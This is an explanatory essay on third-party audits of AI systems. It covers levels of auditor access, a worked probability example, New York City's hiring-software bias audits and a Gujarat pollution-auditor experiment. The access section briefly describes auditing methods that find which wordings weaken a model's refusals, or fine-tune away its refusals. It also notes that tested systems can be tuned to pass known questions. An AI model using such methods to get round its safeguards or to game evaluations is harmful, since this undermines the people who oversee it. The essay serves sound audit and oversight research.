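# Third-party audits as grounds for believing that an AI system is safe

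## What an audit must do for someone who relies on it

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of both the developer and its customers examines the system or the company that developed it. The auditor compares what it finds with something stated in advance (the developer's own safety claims, a technical standard, a law) and reports a conclusion to people, most of whom could not have done the work themselves. Aerospace has had audits of how the parts of an aircraft work together since the 1960s (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*). AI auditing is much younger, and in September 2026 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit. Proposals are further along than practice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment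 Right*, from the same month, lists licensed private auditors (which several US bills and laws now provide for), a single independent testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors working inside AI companies.

A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes might buy it from a small firm, which rents a large language model from the developer that trained it. Nobody at the hospital can inspect the model, and the small firm can do little more than try it out. Both are relying parties, meaning that they act on an audit result without having done the audit. Regulators and insurers are often in the same position. Accountants built this relationship into their definitions long ago. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian text, describes a practitioner who gathers enough evidence to raise the confidence of "intended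 users other than the responsible party". The accountancy body ICAEW describes a case close to the hospital's, in which a client asks for a report on an outside company that runs some service for it. The client who will use the report normally commissions it. In AI, the developer usually pays. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), most third-party audits of algorithms today come from a separate organisation paid by the audited company.

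### Audit, evaluation and assurance

An evaluation is one or more tests that measure what a system can do or tends to do. An auditor may use evaluations as evidence, alongside documents, logs and interviews with staff. Much of what is called AI auditing is closer to evaluation. Davis and colleagues take three conditions from aerospace certification: the auditors are independent and external, they follow a traceable process under some standard, and they test at the level where the faults would arise, so a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. Work labelled as AI auditing often lacks such conditions, including independence.

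Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, instead distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. Someone who tries to break into a developer's computers generates a fact, while someone who judges the overall risk from that result and fifty others is analysing evidence, which comes several steps later. Buck finds it odd that the best-known papers on AI auditing combine the two, since the skills seem so different. The distinction is useful to the hospital because even an excellent test of one capability falls far short of an overall judgment of the product.

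Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, given to people who did not examine the system themselves. CDEI, the British government's adviser on data ethics, meant the same thing by "justified trust". Some authors use the word for an activity instead. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a constructive review, throughout a system's life, of both how a team builds the system and what the system does, with the audit as one part. The paper also defines a third party loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so an employee on another team at the same company might qualify. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders tend not to believe internal auditors, partly because companies seldom publish what those auditors find.

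### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrowed the usual terms for access from software testing. An auditor might, for example, want to know whether a model will refuse to help someone break into a computer network.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to the system and read its outputs. For example, the auditor can ask for help in a thousand different phrasings and count the refusals.

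Grey-box access also gives the auditor a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. If a refusal was only slightly more probable than "Sure, here is how", the auditor can see that the request is worth testing further. Automated attacks can also use these probabilities as a guide.

White-box access gives the auditor the whole system, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The auditor can then calculate which change of wording would most weaken the model's refusal, rather than guess. The auditor can also train the model a little further on a few examples to see whether the refusals disappear. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) gives this check as a typical reason for wanting the weights.

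Casper and colleagues treat access to documents, including training data, source code and the results of the developer's internal tests, as a separate category called outside-the-box access. An auditor who has the weights but no documents can attack the model but still not know how the company decided to release it. Access to staff may matter as much as access to documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to staff.

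*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access, where the auditor sees only the system's outputs, as the minimum for an audit. It argues that this access yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, and that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Google made a stronger claim while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, saying that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and their objections are hard to answer. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all. The auditor cannot tell whether the model itself refused or a filter in front of it did. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box access therefore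 provides real evidence only about the inputs the auditor chose. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of leading models had the same access as ordinary users, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

### Safe for what?

An auditor can only show that a system is safe for a particular use, against named risks, to a level that somebody has decided to tolerate. Suppose the hospital's software leaves an allergy out of one summary in a thousand. That error rate may be acceptable if doctors also read the full notes, but not if the summary replaces them.

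The risks named in an audit matter just as much. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a modest audit ends with the finding that three weeks of testing through the developer's programming interface produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The hospital can learn nothing about allergies from this finding. Even on cyberattacks, the system might still help occasionally, or help with old attacks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four families of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Audits of any kind may miss some harms that appear only over many years.

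Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud and the much smaller job the auditor agreed to do. The gap arises when readers skip the qualifications in the audit report.

### From a clean report to a justified belief

Suppose the auditor reports no serious problem. For the hospital to conclude that its software is safe enough, five things have to be true.

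1. The audit would have found the flaw. The probability that an audit finds a flaw of a given kind, if the flaw is there, is its sensitivity. When an auditor with low sensitivity finds nothing, the hospital has learned very little.
2. The auditor reports what it finds. It may want the developer's next contract, or the developer may hold a right to cut the text.
3. The system examined is the system in use. The auditor may have tested a bare model, while the hospital runs that model with a search tool, a filter and another firm's instructions around it. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% the full system.
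4. The finding still holds. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them.
5. The evidence is strong enough for the decision. A report that justifies trying the software on old records may not justify using it in intensive care.

An audit that fails at one point can't make up for it by doing well at another. If the auditor examines the wrong version of the system, even an excellent examination is about as useful to the hospital as no examination.

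Some invented numbers show how much a clean report can lower the probability that a system has a serious flaw. Suppose one system in ten of this type has such a flaw, the audit finds it in 60% of the systems that have it, and the auditor wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound systems. Among 2,000 such systems, 200 have the flaw and 1,800 do not.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor finds a problem | 120 | 90 | 210 |
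| Auditor finds nothing | 80 | 1,710 | 1,790 |
| No problem made public, if half of all adverse findings are suppressed | 140 | 1,755 | 1,895 |

With an honest auditor, 1,790 systems get a clean report and 80 of them are flawed, which is about 4.5%. In general, if *p* is the prior chance of a flaw, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

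which here comes to (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.895. The audit has roughly halved the risk. With a sensitivity of 90% the figure would be 1.2%, and with 20% it would be 8.6%, hardly better than no audit.

If half of all adverse findings go unreported, those systems look like the ones that passed. This adds 60 flawed systems and 45 sound ones to the group that appears to have passed. The chance that a system in this group is flawed rises to 140 / 1,895, or about 7.4%. More than half of the audits' benefit is lost, although the auditors tested exactly as well as before.

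The calculation assumes that a flaw is either present or absent, that suppression affects true and false alarms equally, and that the hospital cannot tell a suppressed finding from a clean one. The 10% is also a guess that needs defending. If suppressed reports instead never appear, and the hospital trusts only systems with a published clean report, the risk stays at 4.5%. Of the 105 systems with suppressed findings, 60 (57%) have the flaw, so the hospital has reason to assume the worst when a report is missing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do something similar when a company refuses them access without good grounds. Buck sees a drawback in this approach. Harsh scores for secrecy may be inaccurate estimates, and when the rating project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible.

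The 60% also needs care, because the developer will have run its own tests before the auditor arrives, and the auditor needs to catch the flaws that those tests missed. *Who Audits Whom* treats this as a matter of correlation when one AI system audits another, since two systems that run on the same underlying model are likely to share blind spots. Suppose the developer and the auditor would each miss 40% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 16% of flaws get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula gives 28%, so the auditor misses 70% of the flaws that got past the developer, and its useful sensitivity is 30%. In the example, a clean report from this auditor leaves a risk of 7.6% even if the auditor is honest, slightly more than a clean report from an independent auditor that hides half of its findings.

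Changes to the system further reduce the assurance an audit provides. If there is a one-in-five chance that the hospital is running a version materially different from the audited one, and that version is as risky as an unaudited system, the risk rises from 4.5% to 5.6%.

Whether any of these risks is low enough depends on how much harm a serious flaw would do. At a risk of 4.5%, using the software makes sense on average only if that harm would be less than about 22 times the software's benefit to the hospital. The limit is about 14 times at 7.4%, and 10 times with no audit. All three risks may be acceptable if the software drafts letters. Perhaps none is acceptable if it sets drug doses, and the hospital should then ask for a stronger audit or keep a person in charge of the dose.

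### Two opening positions

Brundage and colleagues argue for relying on auditors because developers have good reasons to withhold many of the facts that bear on safety. A full account of a model's safeguards would help people who want to defeat them, and anyone could copy published weights. Some systems never leave the company. Even if everything were public, few customers could interpret it. They must therefore rely either on the developer, which has a conflict of interest, or on an independent expert who has seen the private evidence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of this work, because agencies struggle to hire specialists and to keep pace. Many of these authors belong to organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the answer, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. The *FMF Technical Report on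 Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, makes the more modest claim that such assessments "may help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims" in appropriate contexts.

Under this arrangement, the relying party receives a conclusion but cannot see the grounds for it. Buck calls the process evidence-laundering, without meaning it as an insult, because the auditor takes in private facts and reports only that "things look ok." The relying party therefore has to trust the auditor's judgment as well as its honesty.

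Sceptics worry that people will trust an audit too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks a badly built system of assessment could miss the most consequential risks and protect AI companies more than people. Apollo Research, itself an auditor, concedes part of this. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists several possible limits of audits, including false confidence, safety washing (using an audit to look safe) and developers who tune their systems to pass.

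In the worked example, false confidence does harm when it leads the hospital to drop its own checks. Suppose those checks caught half of all serious flaws and had the same 5% false-alarm rate as the audit, so a system that passed them had a 5.5% chance of a serious flaw. The hospital then receives a clean audit report and drops the checks to save money. If the auditor is honest and as good as assumed, the risk falls slightly, to 4.5%. If half of all adverse findings are suppressed, the risk rises to 7.4%, and the hospital would have been safer with no audit. If the hospital had kept its own checks, and they had missed different flaws from the auditor, even the compromised audit would have reduced the risk to about 4%.

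The two positions are surprisingly compatible. An expert with private access may be the only person who can check a confidential claim, and may still leave the customer worse off. Whether that happens depends on quantities that researchers can try to measure, above all how often auditors find existing flaws and how often they report them.

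## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, long enough for researchers to study the results. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants, or staff up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit's results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The people who rely on these audits are mainly job applicants, who have little chance of testing the software themselves.

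The law covers a tool only if its output (a score, tag or ranking, for example) substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. The same program can therefore be covered at one company but not at another where recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the CV. In practice, each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool.

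The employer is responsible for getting the audit done, though the software's vendor may arrange it. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still pays the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The employer must then post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group. It must also post the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown and the date it began using the tool. An audit counts for one year, although its results may no longer describe the model by then. Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day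 of unlawful use is a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

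Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators have long used, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144, however, sets no passing score. The city explained in June 2023 that the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result, and pointed employers to the separate laws against discrimination. In a hypothetical example in the city's rules, software scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, against 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's ratio is 0.33. An employer could post that result and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144.

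Twelve people is a very small group, and the ratio is reported without a margin of error. If a tool treated men and women alike, selection rates as far apart as 40% and 28% would still turn up by chance about 7% of the time with 100 applicants of each sex. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen, though the ratio would still be 0.70.

Bad software can also have a good ratio. The ratio does not measure validity, meaning whether the people selected are better at the job. Software that picked names at random would score close to 1.0, and so would a tool that chose the 40 strongest men and the 40 weakest women. The ratio does not measure accuracy either. If the tool misreads one woman's CV and advances a less qualified woman in her place, the first woman loses her chance at the job but the ratio stays the same. The required calculations also leave out age and disability.

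For scoring tools, the published ratio also may not reflect who gets interviewed, because it is based on who scores above the median, and few employers interview everyone who does. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a published ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

### What the posted audits contained

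For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Almost all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applications, but the team found audits for only about 2% of those companies.

The auditors mostly worked from records. In the example in the city's rules, the vendor gives the auditor data on past applicants, and the auditor calculates the rates. The auditor does not have to submit any applications to the software, so an audit can involve even less than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

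Three-quarters of the audit reports used historical data, and another 16% used test data. The rules allow test data when there are too few real records, but the city has set no requirements for how to create it. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, so their results gave no information about the hiring tool.

Historical data has a different weakness. An auditor may pool records from several employers, and an employer using the tool for the first time may rely entirely on other companies' records. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Several companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue had posted partly identical results. An applicant who wants to know how a tool behaves for one job at one company may therefore learn only its average behaviour across companies that set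 different cut-off scores and hire for different jobs.

Missing data made the ratios even less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the ones counted. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.95, and there are 25 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 25 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 38 / 125, or 30.4%, and the ratio to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such lower bounds for the posted audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in this worst case, which puts all the applicants with missing data in one group. When the team assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

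Some vendors and auditors still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of that audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### What silence meant

Wright and colleagues studied employers that posted nothing as well as those that posted audits. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Most of the employers were companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

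The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had posted both. Even among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have put the documents somewhere obscure, sent its notices by email, or chosen to keep its audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell a company that is breaking the law from one that the law does not cover. Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

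An applicant can infer little from finding that an employer has posted no audit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all employers use a tool that the law covers, and 5% of all employers post an audit. Of every 100 employers, 95 post no audit, and 45 of those use a covered tool. Finding no audit therefore lowers the chance that a given employer uses a covered tool only from 50% to 47%. In the hospital example, a missing report was grounds for assuming the worst because the hospital knew that an audit had taken place, but the New York applicant doesn't know whether there was anything to audit.

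Some evidence suggests that employers did hide bad results. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in those interviews said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer in the compliance study had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

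A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a posted ratio of 0.70 as evidence in a discrimination case, while the city's fines for not posting an audit come to at most $547,500 a year. A company's lawyers might well advise it not to post. The applicant then never sees the finding, even though the auditor did honest work and reported it faithfully to the client.

The published ratios are weaker evidence that companies hide poor results than they first appear. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.80 among 386, while the auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Much of this gap may arise because Wright and colleagues counted ratios, while the auditors were describing tools. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance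 of falling below 0.80, a report with 30 ratios would have roughly an even chance of containing at least one. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of the audits in their larger collection. That is close to what the auditors described, so the main evidence for hidden results is what the auditors said about their clients.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In a December 2025 report covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells these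 bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

The Department had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including some with the auditors' independence and the data they used. If all 17 were real and included the one the Department found, the Department caught about 6% of them. Its review covered only companies that researchers had already listed as having posted an audit, so it could not have caught an employer that used a covered tool without posting one.

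The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate why there were so few complaints. This leaves the most serious problem unsolved, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them can't complain about it.

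In 2026 the agency that enforces New York City's hiring-audit law changed more than the law itself. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients that November, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money, more staff and a new research division. The firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, but neither this requirement nor the changes at the agency show that the audits work.

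### What an applicant or the city could learn

Suppose an applicant finds an audit that reports an impact ratio of 0.70 for women. She learns that the tool favoured men in the data the auditor used, which she could not have found out alone. She still can't tell whether it favours men for this job, or whether a human recruiter would treat her better, since no law makes employers publish their recruiters' bias. She may ask for a different selection process, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to offer one, so her realistic choice is whether to apply.

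The city could make better use of the same figure. Its Commission on Human Rights, which handles discrimination claims, could treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate that employer, and similarly low ratios at several companies could point to a faulty product. The city would need the audits in one place to do this, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public collection kept by the Department. They also found that employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record of any change.

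Wright and colleagues nevertheless defend the law as a first step. They think it is most likely to do good inside companies, by making employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results and ask whether they need the tools at all. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. The law also gave auditors work and produced public data, where there had been very little of either, and the studies that exposed its faults depended on that data. This seems a fair defence of the law as an experiment, but a weaker defence of its value to applicants, because a company that drops its software may go back to recruiters who discriminate more and whose decisions nobody is measuring.

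Some fixes to the law look fairly simple. Wright and colleagues propose that it cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, no matter how much weight the employer claims to give the result, and that all audits be kept in a common repository. An applicant who knew that a company used such a system could then look for its audit and report a violation if it was missing.

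## A field experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

In New York, an employer or software vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in nearly every other audited industry. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when someone else does both. Working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, they changed the rules for some factories' auditors for two years and measured how honest the auditors were.

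Farmers sued the state of Gujarat in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders. The High Court then ordered yearly outside audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired an audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

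The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors presumably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

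### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a reformed system and 240 stayed in the ordinary one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. They paid auditors from a central pool raised for the study, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then did what Duflo and colleagues call backchecks. They returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

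In the second year the researchers also began paying auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, whose auditors had not been told that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the pollution auditors reported under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

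### False readings and real pollution

The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors also reported that 73% of plants were at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because the plant passes and the reading is still believable.

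The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants in the final audit season, treating the backchecks as the truth.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings above the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and made a report of compliance far more informative. In the ordinary system, a plant chosen at random had a 44% chance of exceeding the limit for any one pollutant. After an auditor reported that the pollutant was within the limit, the chance was still at least 34% (28.8 / 84.5). In the reformed system, the same report lowered the chance from 39% to perhaps 8%.

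Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the reformed rules. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system. The auditors in the ordinary system could have measured pollution properly but had little reason to.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution again. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system also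 widened the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest. The regulator's records show that when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. So honest audits probably changed factories' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them. New York attaches no penalty to a bad impact ratio, so making auditors more honest might change little there.

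### Which change did the work?

Every plant in the reformed system got the whole package of changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In particular, it can't show whether who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays it. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change alone, and they expected some of the changes to fail on their own. An auditor who gets a higher fee but never faces a check can simply keep the extra money. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, even with some checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling will be tempted to skip it.

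Pay for accuracy started a year later than the other reforms, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The ordinary system had no comparable jump. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomly withhold them from anyone, so something else might have changed at the same time. The evidence for backchecks is weaker. Auditors in the ordinary system seemed to report more accurately after a surprise check at one of their plants.

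Gujarat extended part of the package to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, the regulator was still reading the reports itself instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. The state had therefore left out the part of the package most likely to catch a lie. The experiment provides no estimate of how well this reduced version works.

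India's national audit rules of 2025 also copy only part of the experiment's design. They bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they examine, and Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a random process will assign projects. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

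### How far the result carries over to AI

New York's hiring audits are the easiest AI audits to reform in this way, because an impact ratio is simple arithmetic that a second auditor with the same data could recalculate with little work. The city could assign auditors from a pool, pay them a fixed fee and recheck a fifth of their work. The State Comptroller's review of the posted audits was already a crude backcheck.

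Audits of the most capable general-purpose models are much harder to check. Suppose one auditor finds that a model helps with 2% of requests for cyberattacks, and another finds 10%. They may have asked different questions, or one may have tried harder to get around refusals, and there is no legal limit to compare either figure against. A second team could expose invented results by repeating the first team's tests exactly, but it would miss any flaw those tests can't detect. Paying auditors to agree with each other might discourage them from trying unusual tests.

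AI also has few auditors to assign. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were working at the plants, and more firms wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees assessing the safety of leading models. Many of these organisations specialise, for example Apollo Research in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, so one chosen at random could easily lack the skills for the job.

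The most serious difference may be access. A pollution auditor needs a day at the factory and some sample bottles, while an AI auditor may need model weights, internal documents, engineers' time and early access to the next model, all of which the developer can at present refuse. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their conclusions to protect future access. This pressure remains even when the developer doesn't pay the assessor. METR, for example, takes no payment from developers for its assessments but still needs their permission to do them. A reform like Gujarat's would therefore have to give the assigned auditor both a fee and a right to examine the system.

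The experiment is still relevant to AI. It showed that state-certified professional auditors measuring something fairly simple reported falsely on a large scale when the companies they examined hired them. AI auditors have more room for judgment, so it would be harder to prove that they had slanted a conclusion. They may care more about safety than Gujarat's auditors cared about pollution, but people who rely on their audits have no good way to check that.

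### Who else could choose and pay?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. Almost six years later, Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend an alternative to the audited company paying the auditor, because they found so little evidence on the options. They still wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

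Under the mildest reforms, the developer still hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that payment never depend on the result, and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They would also standardise contracts so that developers can't seek out auditors who offer easy terms. These rules would be fairly quick to adopt, but Gujarat's ordinary system already had limits on repeat work and a threat of decertification, and auditors there still reported so many false readings.

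Such rules can also exclude too many auditors. Many AI experts own shares in the leading companies, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, and ask everyone else to disclose theirs. Other professions treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Under a 10% limit, an auditor would need at least ten clients, which may be impossible for a firm that works only for the developers of the most capable models.

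With a pooled fund, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay it, with an oversight board to set the rules. The money could come from a levy on the industry, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits than happen now. Of the proposals, a pooled fund is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, provided the fund's managers also pick the auditors and check their work.

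The managers would have to set a fee without knowing what a good AI audit costs. Auditors will cut corners if the fee is too low, and they can still do so with a generous fee if nobody checks their work. A fund run by an industry body might also favour auditors whom the developers like, especially if two or three companies supply most of the money. Frequent reassignment would be wasteful, since an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

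Business customers could pay instead. The hospital from the earlier example wants the truth about its software, so an auditor it paid would have little reason to flatter the developer. But one hospital can hardly afford to audit a large language model, and each hospital would prefer that another one paid. Requiring all customers to contribute would solve this, but that would again be a levy.

Insurers look like good candidates to pay auditors because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention for this reason. Trout (2025) is more cautious in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, despite working at an AI insurance company. Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Critics of regulation by insurance also point to insurers that charged too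 little to win customers, or encouraged box-checking to avoid liability.

Trout concludes that the market is unlikely to solve these problems for AI by itself. He proposes a legal requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. He would bar a developer from using an insurer of its own. Joint ownership gives each developer a reason to want the others to be careful, but it also puts the audited companies back in charge of the insurer that pays the auditors, so the insurer's staff would need some protection from its owners.

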